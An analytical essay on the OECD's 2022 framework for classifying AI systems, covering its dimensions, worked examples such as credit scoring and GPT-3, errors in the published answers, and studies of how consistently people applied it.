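# The OECD framework for classifying AI systems: its risk-assessment aims and its worked examples

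## What the framework was for and how it works

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems is a checklist for describing who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whom it affects, what data and model it runs on, and what happens to its output. The OECD (2022) published it in February 2022 for policymakers, regulators and legislators who had to decide which AI systems needed close attention. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body through which 38 countries, most of them wealthy democracies, compare policies and agree on common standards.

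The OECD explained in a 2020 blog post that a bank deciding on loans and a streaming service suggesting films can use essentially the same technique. A bad film suggestion wastes an evening, but a wrongly refused loan can keep a family from buying a home. A rule aimed at the technique would treat the two alike. The technique still matters, because a neural network's output is generally harder to explain than that of some older statistical methods. A regulator therefore needs to know both how a system works and where it is used. The OECD made the same point in its post announcing the framework's 2022 launch, using the example of facial recognition, which is convenient for unlocking a phone but can threaten civil liberties elsewhere.

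### The Principles, the definition and regulation by risk

The checklist builds on the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the organisation's governing council adopted in May of that year. It contains the ten OECD AI Principles, which are five values for those who build or use AI and five recommendations to governments. A Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that sign up make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

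| Values for those who build or use AI | Recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| 1.1 People and planet | 2.1 Investment in research and development |
| 1.2 Human rights, privacy, fairness | 2.2 Data, computing power, technologies |
| 1.3 Transparency, explainability | 2.3 Policy and regulatory environment |
| 1.4 Robustness, security, safety | 2.4 Jobs, automation, skills |
| 1.5 Accountability | 2.5 International cooperation |

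Explainability here means people affected by an output can understand how it was produced. Robustness means a system keeps working properly under misuse or other adverse conditions. The council revised the text in 2024 and moved the passages on traceability and risk management into Principle 1.5, but the numbering above is still correct.

The framework's structure comes from the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that influences its environment by producing recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. Such a system takes in data or human-written rules, uses them to form a model of its surroundings, and uses the model to arrive at options. The OECD's expert group removed "decisions" from the definition for the framework because it considered deciding a matter for the humans who create a system. In November 2023, after the framework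 report came out in 2022, the OECD replaced the definition, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Under the current definition, a system infers from its input how to generate outputs, including content and decisions.

The classification was also meant to support risk-based regulation, in which rules get stricter as the risk a system poses rises. The OECD says policymakers like this approach because it concentrates oversight where it is most needed and spares other developers needless hurdles. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Such rules require someone to determine which level a system belongs to. This is hard enough that the Commission has since drafted guidance with practical examples to help companies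 judge whether their systems are high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

### From four dimensions to five

Work on the framework began in February 2020. More than 60 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part. Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic co-chaired the work. Karine Perset, of the OECD's permanent staff, led the drafting.

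The OECD's 2021 consultation draft grouped its criteria (individual questions) into four dimensions: Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. Context covered a lot, from a system's industry and business function to its effects on human rights. The OECD took public comments from 31 May to 30 June 2021 and then made what it called "significant revisions". The final version splits Context in two. The criteria on users, affected groups, choice, rights and well-being moved to a new dimension, People and Planet, along with the criterion on displacement of workers from Task and Output. The remaining Context criteria became Economic Context. Several criteria that were optional in the draft also joined the basic set in the 2022 report. They cover well-being, critical functions, business model, and whether a model is trained centrally or across many separate devices.

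A hiring tool that the OECD (2021) used as an example in its consultation slides illustrates the five dimensions. The answers about the tool are sorted here under the later headings.

The People and Planet dimension includes users' competency (graded from amateur to AI expert), the groups a system affects, and optionality, or how far people can opt out of, challenge or reverse the system's output. The hiring tool's users are job candidates and personnel staff, all amateurs in AI, and its output can affect their rights.

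Economic Context includes the system's industry, its business function and whether it serves a critical function, meaning an activity whose disruption would seriously harm safety, essential services or the economy. A system can operate in a critical sector without serving a critical function, as in the OECD's example of time-tracking software used by hospitals and banks. The hiring tool's business function is human resources, and it serves no critical function.

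Under Data and Input, the person filling in the checklist records where the data came from, how often they change and whether they identify anyone. The hiring tool uses personal data that identify people. Candidates supply some of these data, and algorithms observe or derive the rest.

The AI Model dimension covers a model's technical type and whether the model keeps changing after release. A symbolic model follows rules that people wrote, a statistical one finds patterns in data, and a hybrid like the hiring tool does both.

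Task and Output covers what the system does (the seven listed tasks include recognition, forecasting and personalisation) and its action autonomy, or how far it acts on its output without human involvement. With no autonomy, a person chooses whether to use the output. A low-autonomy system acts if a human agrees, a medium one acts unless a human vetoes, and a high one acts alone. The slides list the hiring tool as medium but describe it as making recommendations for a human to carry out, which sounds more like none or low by these definitions.

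### How a criterion leads to a Principle

Most criteria in the framework have a short note, headed "Why does this matter?", that names the Principles at stake. A regulator who has recorded a fact about a system can use the note to find the policy concern that fact raises.

If a dataset leaves out or misrepresents a group of people, a system built on it may treat them badly, so the note on data quality refers to Principle 1.2 (fairness). It also refers to Principle 1.4, because the same flaw makes the system less reliable. The note on business function is also relevant to fairness. Its example is a forecasting algorithm that a company might use to improve logistics or to support hiring decisions. As with the films and the loans, the policy implications depend on the use, here within a single company.

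Transparency (1.3) comes up wherever a system's output can affect human rights, as in criminal sentencing, educational opportunities or job screening. According to the note on this, one of the most detailed, such cases often require formal mechanisms for transparency and accountability, including disclosure of the AI's role and a way to appeal. The note on user competency lists 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 without explaining why they apply. A plausible reason is that an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a bank clerk, and an untrained user is less likely to notice a malfunction.

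Robustness (1.4) matters most clearly in critical functions, where a failure also affects people who don't use the system. Regulators often already have special powers over these functions. For example, the EU's Network and Information Security Directive had member states supervise the cybersecurity of operators in energy, transport, water, health and finance without waiting for an incident.

Accountability (1.5) depends partly on who made the model and who changed it. A developer that trains and maintains a model many organisations use unmodified is usually best placed to manage most of the risk, but many of those duties shift to a customer that retrains the model on other data. A model that keeps learning in use raises a related difficulty, because its behaviour may change in ways nobody foresaw, and the note on model evolution cites both 1.4 and 1.5.

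There are no notes on optionality or breadth of deployment, although the OECD elsewhere treats both as typical grounds for assigning a risk level. A few of the principle numbers are also wrong. The note on affected groups gives "Principle 2.2" for policy and regulatory frameworks, which is 2.3, and another note wrongly assigns robustness to 1.5. These errors are easy to correct, but the lack of thresholds matters more. A regulator learns from the notes that a system that changes in use raises questions of accountability, but has to decide without further guidance how much change is too much.

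### Keeping the form simple

The OECD wanted people without technical training to be able to use the framework. A single table lists all the criteria, each with a question in fairly plain words, such as "Can users challenge or correct the output?" The OECD (2022) also published the table as half of a two-page summary.

The OECD supplied sample checklists for the two broadest criteria, human rights and well-being. The human rights checklist covers liberty, freedom of expression, equality, property and other rights, and the well-being checklist covers areas such as health, housing, income and work-life balance. For each item, the user ticks either "outcome-dependent" or "no impact".

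Of the 37 criteria in the main table, 13 are in curly brackets, which mark questions on which objective and consistent information is often unavailable, for example because it is a trade secret or the system is too new. A survey during the consultation helped the OECD decide which criteria to bracket. Nine of the 13 fall under Data and Input or AI Model, so users are most likely to leave the technical half of the checklist incomplete. The brackets are not entirely consistent. The OECD gives a system's impact on well-being as an example of something hard to know early in deployment, but that criterion has no bracket.

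The OECD acknowledges that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of use, because a very accurate assessment may need in-depth information that the average user does not have. It chose ease of use for this first version and left the search for better measures of rights and well-being to later work.

### What the answers are for, and when to collect them

The OECD listed five uses for the checklist. It can give people from different fields a common understanding of AI. It can supply the entries for public registers of algorithms, which several governments were building at the time. It can also be the starting point for more detailed lists in a single sector. Two British health bodies were already adapting it in this way to sort technologies for assessment: the medicines regulator MHRA, and NICE, which evaluates whether treatments are worth their cost. The other two uses depended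 on future work. One was a risk-assessment tool that would weight the answers, and the other was to inform rules on mitigation (measures that reduce a risk), compliance and enforcement.

What someone can answer on the checklist depends on when they fill it in. The OECD separates AI "in the lab" (a system's conception and development before deployment) from AI "in the field" (its use and evolution afterwards). In the lab, a developer can describe the data, the model and the task. Those three dimensions suit controls that apply before release, such as a requirement to check training data. In the field, all five dimensions apply, and they suit controls that apply after release, such as monitoring. The OECD expects classifications to change, since a pilot project may spread across a whole industry or a model may take in new data.

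This division is awkward for a regulator who wants to act early. Often the best reason to check a system before release is that it will serve a critical function or affect someone's rights, but the OECD covers those questions under the dimensions it links to systems in the field. Before deployment, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's account of the intended use.

### What the OECD left out

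The OECD framework does not cover how a company governs its AI, what safeguards it has put in place, or how anyone enforces the rules. It excludes military uses, although "defence" appears in its list of industries. It works best for a particular application in a particular setting, and less well for a general-purpose system that could be used in any setting.

The rights checklist has a narrower gap. A tick under "outcome-dependent" shows that a system could affect, say, equality, for better or worse, but not how likely that is. According to a note under the checklist, a risk assessment would usually include the likelihood of a harm, its impact and the measures taken against it.

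A completed checklist therefore describes a system but does not assign it a risk level. According to the OECD, the risk level usually depends on how serious and how probable the harm is, how many people the system reaches, and how much choice they have. The checklist records reach and choice directly. It covers seriousness only indirectly, mainly through the question on critical functions, and has no question about probability. Two employers could give identical answers about the same hiring tool even if one tests it for bias every month and the other never does.

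## Four systems put through the checklist

The OECD chose nine systems to illustrate and test the checklist. The expert group filled in the whole checklist for four of them: a credit-scoring system, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, Qlector LEAP (which helps run a factory) and OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-3. The table gives the group's answers for these four to the questions that bear most directly on risk. The other five systems are a shopping recommendation engine, a voice assistant, C-CORE (which looks for icebergs in satellite images), CASTER (which predicts interactions between drugs) and Face Image Quality (which rates photos for developers of facial recognition).

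| | Credit scoring | AlphaGo Zero | Qlector LEAP | GPT-3 for creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Amateurs (bank employees) | Experts (its engineers) | Amateurs to experts | Amateurs |
| People affected | Consumers, the bank | None for now | Consumers, workers, businesses | Workers, consumers |
| Optionality | Cannot opt out | Some, if deployed | Varies | Can opt out |
| Rights affected | Rule of law, equality, property, economic and social rights | None | Personal integrity, equality | Rule of law, freedom of thought, equality, democratic institutions |
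| Critical function | Yes | No | Depends on the goods made | No |
| Breadth of deployment | Broad | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Personal data | Yes, identified | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Action autonomy | Low | High | Medium | Low |

### Credit scoring, answer by answer

The credit-scoring system takes in records of how people repaid earlier loans, along with rules that experts wrote, and produces a score. The bank uses the score when it decides whether to lend.

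The system's users are bank employees with no training in AI, which the checklist links to transparency (1.3), robustness (1.4) and accountability (1.5). The people affected are mainly consumers. The checklist links this to transparency and, because consumers often already have legal protection, to the regulatory environment (2.3). The OECD's example is the EU's data protection regulation, which lets people refuse to be subject to automated decisions in some circumstances.

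Applicants cannot opt out of credit scoring, and the score may affect several of their rights. That effect on rights makes the principles of transparency and accountability relevant. The OECD itself uses credit scores as an example here, saying people broadly agree that a score should not be the only decisive factor in a decision with a large effect on someone's life. The system also serves a critical function, which makes the principle of robustness relevant. Its deployment is "broad", meaning roughly one sector across several countries, so a systematic error could shut many people out of borrowing at once.

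The data come from the applicants, their payment histories and earlier ratings, and they identify people by name or equivalent, which raises privacy and fairness issues (1.2). The OECD lists salary as data the bank updates from time to time, daily payments as real-time data, and gender as an example of data that stay the same. Using gender in a credit score raises an obvious question about discrimination. But the note on how often data change covers only data that do change, and it links them to accountability, so a regulator has to notice the fairness problem without help from the note.

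Data quality is listed as "unknown", which should worry a regulator about both fairness and robustness. The model combines rules with statistics and keeps adapting to incoming data, which raises concerns about robustness and accountability. Its main task is forecasting, where the OECD thinks accountability may require a human in the loop. The last relevant question is whether users get enough information to understand the output, and the answer is "context-dependent". Earlier answers repeatedly raise transparency as a concern, but this is the only one that could show whether the system is transparent, and it doesn't settle the matter.

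### AlphaGo Zero and autonomy as a sign of risk

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It is the only one of the four systems with high autonomy and the only one with no recorded effect on anyone's rights or well-being. Credit scoring has low autonomy, but it has no opt-out and affects several rights. A regulator who inspected the four systems in order of autonomy would start with AlphaGo Zero and leave credit scoring until last, tied with GPT-3.

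The ranking fails because autonomy describes who carries out an output, not how much harm the output can do. AlphaGo Zero acts on a virtual board, where the worst result is a lost game, so requiring a person to approve each move would make nobody safer. But if a bank let its scoring system refuse loans with no employee involved, the risk to applicants would rise. Autonomy is better understood as something that can worsen an existing risk. This fits the OECD's note on the criterion, which singles out highly autonomous systems in critical functions or in settings where rights are at risk.

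An answer of "low autonomy" can also be falsely reassuring. The system needs the agreement of a bank employee, who has no AI training and may have little reason to disagree with a number on a screen. The answer shows that employees can formally refuse, but a regulator would also want to know how often they do.

The OECD's launch slides, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), give credit scoring medium autonomy, but the report from the same month gives it low autonomy. With medium autonomy, a refusal takes effect unless an employee steps in, so a busy office could refuse applicants whose cases nobody had looked at. Each rating may be right for some banks, because the example describes a type of system that banks can set up in different ways.

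### One form for a whole factory

Qlector LEAP is a collection of models that detect faults on production lines, plan schedules, run simulations, support customer relations and forecast demand. Together they form what some call a digital twin, a software model that tracks what happens in the real factory.

The OECD lists nine business functions for this one system, from maintenance to human resources, so several of the answers are vague. The answer for optionality is "varies". A customer can presumably buy elsewhere, but a worker managed through the system may be unable to opt out. The single answer on autonomy, medium, is also vague, because an alert on a dashboard leaves the decision to a person, while a production schedule might take effect unless someone objects.

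The answer on critical functions is better. In the 2021 draft the OECD answered "No", but its final answer is that it depends on the goods. A medicine factory and a toy factory could run the same software, but only the medicine factory would be likely to cause serious harm if it stopped. The simplest way to fix the other vague answers would be to fill in a separate form for each function, or at least for those that affect workers and customers. That would take longer, but a regulator could then distinguish staff management from machine maintenance.

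### GPT-3 and general-purpose systems

GPT-3 takes in text and produces more text, and developers can build applications on it for almost any industry. The OECD therefore classified one use, creative writing, and said that an application offering medical advice should be treated differently.

The second use would have the same model and training data, so most answers under AI Model and under Data and Input would stay the same. The answers under People and Planet and under Economic Context would change, because medical care is one of the OECD's examples of a critical function and bad advice could injure someone. Most of the answers in the table above come from these two dimensions, so classifying GPT-3 without a use would leave out much of what matters for risk. The OECD cautions at the top of the example in its launch slides that nearly all the answers depend on the application.

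The expert group's answers, however, went beyond creative writing. The group gave the business function as "any" and listed free elections and arbitrary sentencing among the rights at stake. Those answers suit the model as a whole better than a tool for writing stories. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds a related problem across OECD texts from 2019, 2022 and 2024, which gave "AI model" a wider and wider meaning without making clear where a model ends and a system begins.

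The OECD suggests a rough way to recognise a general-purpose system by combining three criteria: the scale of the data, how the model is developed and maintained (for instance, one universal model or one tailored to each customer), and whether the system combines several tasks. The framework brackets all three to show that the information may be unavailable. Two of them also fail to distinguish between the four example systems. Every system is marked "context-dependent" on development and "Yes" on combining tasks, including one that only plays Go.

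The remaining criterion is scale. The answer given for GPT-3 is "very large", which the OECD defines as at least an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the filtered web text, by far the largest part of the training data, came to 570 gigabytes. That is "medium", the same as the factory system Qlector LEAP, so with this answer corrected, none of the three criteria separates the two systems.

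Classifying a model by a single use is harder to defend for newer general-purpose models. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) point out that the OECD's only example of such a model covers one use, while these models have many foreseeable uses with different risks. They still find the framework useful, and advise developers to identify the foreseeable uses early and consider filling in the OECD checklist, or something similar, for each beneficial one.

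This is a sensible repair, but the number of forms grows with the number of uses. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, which Barrett and colleagues want developers to identify separately. Their examples include disinformation and help with making weapons. The OECD checklist has no question about misuse, so someone could fill it in accurately for a writing tool without considering that a customer might use the tool to produce propaganda.

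AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and often use tools such as web search, are even harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that their general-purpose design makes it difficult to determine the context of use in advance. The answers to the questions on industry, critical functions and affected groups depend on that context. An agent that answers customers' questions for one bank is still easy enough to classify, but a personal assistant might book a holiday and then fill in a benefits claim, and the answers would differ for each task.

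The checklist also lacks a good place to record what makes agents distinctive. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) puts them in a class of their own, defined by features such as autonomy, tool use and the pursuit of goals over several steps. The closest OECD criterion is whether a system combines tasks, and the answer is already "Yes" for all four examples. The checklist has no question about which tools or accounts a system can access. It records only one level of action autonomy per system, although an agent might search the web freely but ask permission before it pays for anything. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, maps the common features of agents to the OECD's definition of an AI system. This helps define agents, but to compare the risks of two agents, a regulator needs to know what each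 can do and where people use it.

### Mistakes that would mislead a regulator

The most serious mistake in the published answers is about how credit scoring affects well-being. The 2021 draft listed possible effects on housing and on income and wealth, which are the obvious ones for a loan. The final version omits these and instead lists health, job quality, the environment, social connections, civic engagement, education and work-life balance, all of which the draft had marked "no impact". It looks as if someone copied the wrong column.

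The final rights checklist also drops the draft's row for privacy and the protection of personal data, which the OECD had ticked for credit scoring and Qlector LEAP. The main table of criteria still names privacy as one of the rights to consider, and a user could add it under "Other", but the expert group did not do so in its own examples. The omission matters less for credit scoring, because the answer "identified data" still indicates a privacy concern. For Qlector LEAP, the data are listed as "proprietary" and the question about identifying people is marked "not applicable", which is hard to believe of a system that covers human resources and customer service. A regulator reading the final answers for Qlector LEAP would find nothing to suggest that the factory workers' privacy needs considering.

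The same "not applicable" appears for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained it on text from the web, books and Wikipedia, which contain a great deal about identifiable people. That information is still personal even if it is public.

The wording of another row changed from "fair trial; no punishment without law; effective remedy" in the draft to "rule of law, absence of arbitrary sentencing" in the final checklist. The OECD ticked the new row for credit scoring, where sentencing is irrelevant. The row no longer names effective remedy, a real chance to have a wrong decision put right, which matters a lot to someone a bank has refused.

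The OECD's checklist answer on model evolution for GPT-3 is wrong in a way that could misdirect oversight. The OECD says the model evolves during operation through passive interaction, which means it adapts to a continuous stream of data. According to Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 can pick up a pattern from examples of a task that a user puts in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. This does not change its weights, the numbers set by training, so the next user gets the same model.

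The expert group may have meant this use of examples, but by that standard any model that responds to a prompt would count as evolving. A regulator who accepted the answer would watch for gradual change caused by users, but it is more useful to test GPT-3 again when a developer retrains it or releases a new version.

For Qlector LEAP and the credit-scoring system, the answer to "one model or several?" is "Yes", which doesn't settle the question. It is clear from Qlector LEAP's description that it has several models, but there is no way to tell for the credit-scoring system. The difference matters for robustness because errors can spread from one linked model to the next.

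### Mistakes that do little harm

Credit scoring appears under "human language technologies", a category for systems that work with text and speech. The OECD's draft left this answer open, when the only options were language, vision and robotics. The final list added "automation and/or optimisation", which covers forecasting from structured data and fits credit scoring well, but the expert group did not choose it. No Principle depends on the answer, so the mistake would matter little to a regulator looking at this one system. It would matter more in a public register, where a search for language systems would return credit-scoring systems.

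The OECD also misstates GPT-3's input limit, though none of the criteria uses this number. It gives the limit as 2,048 "distinct characters", whereas Brown and colleagues give 2,048 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, usually several characters long, so the real limit in characters is several times higher.

AlphaGo Zero's answer on evolution is less accurate in the final version than in the draft. The draft answer was active interaction, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. This fairly describes a program that plays against itself, but the final version changed the answer to passive interaction. The error has no practical consequence for a Go program that affects nobody, but it would be serious for a robot working beside people, because a regulator would not know that the robot was learning by trial and error.

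## Whether people gave the same answers

A regulator can compare two completed checklists only if the answers depend on the systems and not on who filled in the form. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the OECD gave credit scoring two different autonomy ratings. Two tests, one begun in 2020 and one held in 2021, measured how often other people agreed. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the first. CSET's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* says that a framework is of little use to policymakers or the public unless people can understand it and use it to reach consistent, accurate answers.

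### CSET's experiment

For the experiment in *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. Each person read one of four frameworks and used it to classify three to five systems from short descriptions, which produced 1,831 classifications.

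Frameworks A, B and C each had two questions, how autonomous a system is and how much impact it has, and differed mainly in how they labelled the levels of autonomy. Framework D was an early, shortened version of the OECD framework. Its nine questions covered sector, impact, critical function, users, data collection, data structure, how the model learns, tasks and autonomy.

Aiken called an answer consistent if at least 65% of the people classifying a system chose it. The threshold is above half so that a real majority probably agreed, even allowing for sampling error. An answer counted as accurate if at least 65% of people matched the experts' answer. Usually three to five experts classified each system and settled on a single answer. The experts sometimes disagreed and didn't know everything about the systems, so Aiken considers accuracy the weaker measure.

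With nine questions and seven systems, the OECD version had 63 system-question pairs. The workers were consistent on 51% of them and accurate on 48%. The difference comes from two answers about CASTER, the drug-interaction system, where the workers agreed with each other but not with the experts.

The workers did best on questions about the system's tasks and its setting. On data structure, they were consistent and accurate for only two of the seven systems, and for three others their answers were no better than random. This is partly because they had read only one paragraph about each system and lacked the knowledge of its data that a developer would have. More information would not resolve every disagreement, though. For Face Image Quality, which only scores photos, 64% of workers saw a risk to fundamental rights, and Aiken suspects that public debate about facial recognition influenced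 them.

### The trouble with autonomy

The clearest failure was in classifying autonomy. With the OECD version, the workers gave a consistent answer for only one of the seven systems, CASTER, and 76% of them rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts had rated it as low.

The two-question frameworks had the same problem, so the length of the OECD version doesn't explain it. Framework C replaced "high", "medium" and "low" with descriptive labels: "action" (the system acts by itself), "decision" (it recommends something for a person to carry out) and "perception" (it flags information for a person to assess). Even so, the workers agreed on autonomy for only two of eight systems. On autonomy and impact, which all the frameworks covered, 44% of answers were consistent when people used Framework C and 43% when they used the OECD version. Framework C did best on the five systems that people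 classified with every framework, with six of ten answers (60%) consistent. Descriptive labels may help, but the evidence is thin because it rests on so few answers.

Framework A had the same four levels of autonomy as the OECD framework. Aiken also calculated how often any two workers gave the same answer. For two systems under Framework A, they agreed 28% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels.

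Eleven US government employees also tried the two-question frameworks. They were consistent on 57% of their impact answers and 29% of their autonomy answers. The group was small and did not use the OECD version, but its results suggest that people who know about policy also have difficulty with the autonomy question.

### Who finished, and who was testing

The 51% may make the OECD version look better than it is, because many people gave up on it. In notes for the OECD's expert group, *OECD Classification Framework* (2021), CSET described the first 114 classifications, by 38 people. People who stopped after reading the OECD version made up 48% of all partial responses, compared with 10% for the other frameworks, even though the OECD version asked people to classify only three systems and the two-question alternative asked for five. Those who continued were probably more patient than average,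 or more comfortable with the material.

In the full results, the workers agreed on autonomy for only three of seven systems, even with the threshold lowered from 65% to a bare majority. This contradicts the notes, which also listed autonomy among the better-answered questions and said a majority chose the right level for all but two systems.

CSET had ties to the framework it examined. One of its directors co-chaired the OECD's expert group, Aiken helped draft the 2022 report, and some of the experts who set the "accurate" answers belonged to the group. Those experts may have shared assumptions with the framework's designers that an outsider would not. This affects accuracy more than consistency, which depends only on the workers. The results were also unflattering enough that CSET is unlikely to have judged the framework leniently.

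### The public survey of June 2021

During the consultation, the OECD invited people from government, business, civil society and academia to classify systems online. It received over 850 responses, but about 700 were incomplete. The analysis uses 151 complete classifications of seven systems. The number per system ranged from 7 for the iceberg detector C-CORE to 51 for the shopping recommendation engine. Another 18 people classified a system of their own choice, so there was nothing to compare their answers with.

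For each question, the OECD reported the share of respondents who gave the same answer, and it rated that share high, medium or low. For questions with two possible answers, "high" meant that over 75% agreed and "medium" that over 66% did. For questions with three, the thresholds were 65% and 50%. The OECD didn't compare the answers with those of experts, so the survey measured consistency but not accuracy.

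The bars differ because some agreement is unavoidable. An even split gives each answer 50% when there are two answers and 33% when there are three, so a raw figure of 70% shows stronger agreement on a three-answer question. The fourth column below adjusts for this, with 0% for an even split and 100% for full agreement.

| Criterion | Possible answers | Average consistency | Adjusted for an even split | Uncertain or blank |
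|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optionality | 2 | 78% | 56% | 25% |
| Human rights | 3 | 70% | 55% | Not given |
| Critical activities | 2 | 70% | 40% | 4% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Data quality | 3 | 52% | 28% | 17% |

Human rights and critical activities have the same raw agreement score, but adjusting for the number of answers shows considerably more agreement about human rights. Agreement about optionality looks strong, though a quarter of responses were uncertain or blank. If the OECD excluded those from its calculation, only about 59% of all respondents gave the most common answer.

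Small groups inflate agreement further. Seven people classified C-CORE. If they had answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, about 66% of them would on average have given the more common answer, and their agreement would have been rated "high" one time in eight.

### Do the OECD's conclusions hold?

The OECD concluded that people agree more about specific applications than about general ones, and the ratings support this. Each specific system had "high" agreement on 10 to 14 of the 24 rated criteria, with credit scoring at 14. Of the two general systems, the recommendation engine had "high" agreement on 4 and the voice assistant on 7. Having few respondents could have raised the agreement ratings for C-CORE, CASTER and Face Image Quality, but credit scoring had 26 respondents and AlphaGo Zero had 28, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

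The second conclusion was that respondents were "significantly better" at classifying People and Planet and Economic Context consistently than the more technical dimensions. The averages show a modest gap:

| Dimension | Average consistency |
|---|---|
| People and Planet | 69.5% |
| Economic Context | 71.3% |
| Data and Input | 65.8% |
| AI Model | 65.0% |
| Task and Output | 64.0% |

The gap looks larger in the ratings, where 57% of those in the first two dimensions are "high", compared with 33% in the three technical ones. But the gap depends on the type of question. On two-answer questions, agreement was about the same in the technical dimensions (76%) as in the others (75%). On three-answer questions, it was lower in the technical dimensions (58%, compared with 67%). For example, people mostly agreed on whether data identify anyone, but not on how good the data are. Regulators may therefore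 find it more useful to break a hard technical question into simple ones than to leave it out.

The OECD also found that technical questions tended to produce many uncertain or blank responses. The highest rate, 31%, was for whether a model is generative (able to produce new data) or discriminative (built to tell categories apart). But the rate was also over 20% for optionality, business model and displacement of workers. Answering these questions takes little knowledge of AI, but it does require knowing how a particular organisation uses the system.

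### Is credit scoring a critical function?

The OECD's 2022 report answered "Yes" to whether credit scoring is critical, while CSET's experts had answered no. More of CSET's workers considered it critical than not, but fewer than 65% did. In the public survey, credit scoring got a "low" rating on this question, meaning that at most 66% of respondents chose the same answer out of the two available.

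The definition allows both answers. If one bank's scoring software fails, its employees can assess applicants by hand, at least for a while, but if scoring stopped across a whole country, lending could come to a halt. *OECD Classification Framework* had already cautioned in its notes that the criterion might be too broad to be useful, and raised the question of how many citizens a disruption would have to harm before it counted.

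This disagreement could affect regulation, because critical functions often come under special supervision. Two regulators could read the same description of a system and reach opposite conclusions about whether that supervision applies. The question would have to specify how widespread and how long a disruption they should imagine; more technical detail about the model wouldn't help them.

### What the OECD changed

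After the survey, the OECD rephrased several questions and bracketed the criteria with inconsistent answers, assuming that these required in-depth knowledge of an application. The brackets match the scores only loosely. Autonomy and the question on how a model is built have no brackets, although both scored 56% and 27% of respondents were uncertain about the latter or didn't answer it. The question on generative and discriminative models has brackets despite scoring 80%, perhaps because so many people couldn't answer it. Technical maturity also has brackets, although respondents agreed strongly on it for six of the seven systems.

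The OECD understandably kept autonomy in the basic set, because policymakers care a great deal about it. But the missing brackets could lead a regulator to trust the answer too much. Asking the operator to describe who can stop an output, and at what point, would be safer than accepting a one-word level of autonomy.

CSET also urged the OECD to ask whether a decision is reversible, a question it considered intuitive for policymakers and easy to link to policy. The final framework covers this under optionality, although the question in the main table is only whether users can "challenge or correct" the output. Correcting an output doesn't always reverse its effects. For example, a bank might withdraw a mistaken loan refusal after the applicant has already lost the house.

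### One checklist or two?

The OECD had also asked in the consultation whether to separate a core checklist from a more technical one, and its expert group was considering this. In its slides, the OECD (2021) said the proposed optional criteria "may be difficult to answer". In the draft, these criteria included critical functions, well-being and data quality.

Some respondents liked the idea of dividing the criteria into core and optional ones, but with conditions. Little (2022), writing for the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE in *Public consultation*, supported the split because it would aid comprehension, but wanted well-being in the core. Walsh (2022), of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, was willing to make technical criteria optional, but warned that a core set could encourage an overly reductionist view of technology. Bioni, Aguiar and colleagues (2021), in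 *Data Privacy Brasil Research Association Response to the Public Consultation*, accepted a split only if risk determined which criteria were core. They disliked the word "optional" because it made the other criteria sound disposable.

Others opposed dividing the questions into core and optional parts. The US privacy group EPIC argued in *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021) that busy assessors would skip anything optional, and that the division was largely arbitrary because both parts contained technical questions. It suggested making every question compulsory and displaying the core answers first. In *Comments to OECD framework for the classification of AI systems*, Tolan, Hupont and two colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, writing in a personal capacity, said that two versions might mislead more than they helped. They objected in particular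 to sorting criteria by how hard they are to answer, since the purpose was to highlight what matters for policy.

Both Tolan and colleagues and Bioni and colleagues wanted data quality in the framework's core, citing fairness and robustness. Tolan and colleagues expected that people could classify systems consistently once such criteria were included, but the survey gives little support for this, since data quality had the lowest consistency of all 24 criteria. Bioni and colleagues expected consistent classification to remain difficult however systematic the framework became.

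The wording of the questions may partly explain why answers differed. EPIC pointed out that the data-quality question asked people to choose "low", "medium" or "high" for statements such as "data is not often incorrect or distorted", and proposed asking how likely the data are to be incorrect. Other questions had no clear answer for some systems. Deshaies (2021), replying for the Canadian government in *Comparison of the OECD's AI Systems Classification Framework*, noted that it was unclear how to describe a system that combines data from several sources. CSET had found the same problem with sectors, since a driverless public shuttle could belong under transport or public administration.

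The OECD eventually published a single checklist, but it put data quality in brackets, so a question that is hard to answer is still less prominent. This seems wrong for data quality, because if observers can't agree on it, a regulator has good reason to ask the developer for test results.

Neither test measured how self-interest might affect a developer's answers, because the participants had nothing to gain from a particular answer. EPIC warned that real assessors will often profit from a system's continued use. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* describes how the institute's members filled in the survey for GPT-3 as an election consultancy might use it, to write posts dissuading people from voting. They concluded that a provider could "easily game the form without explicitly lying". Two employees of the same company might therefore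 give the same answers and still mislead a regulator.

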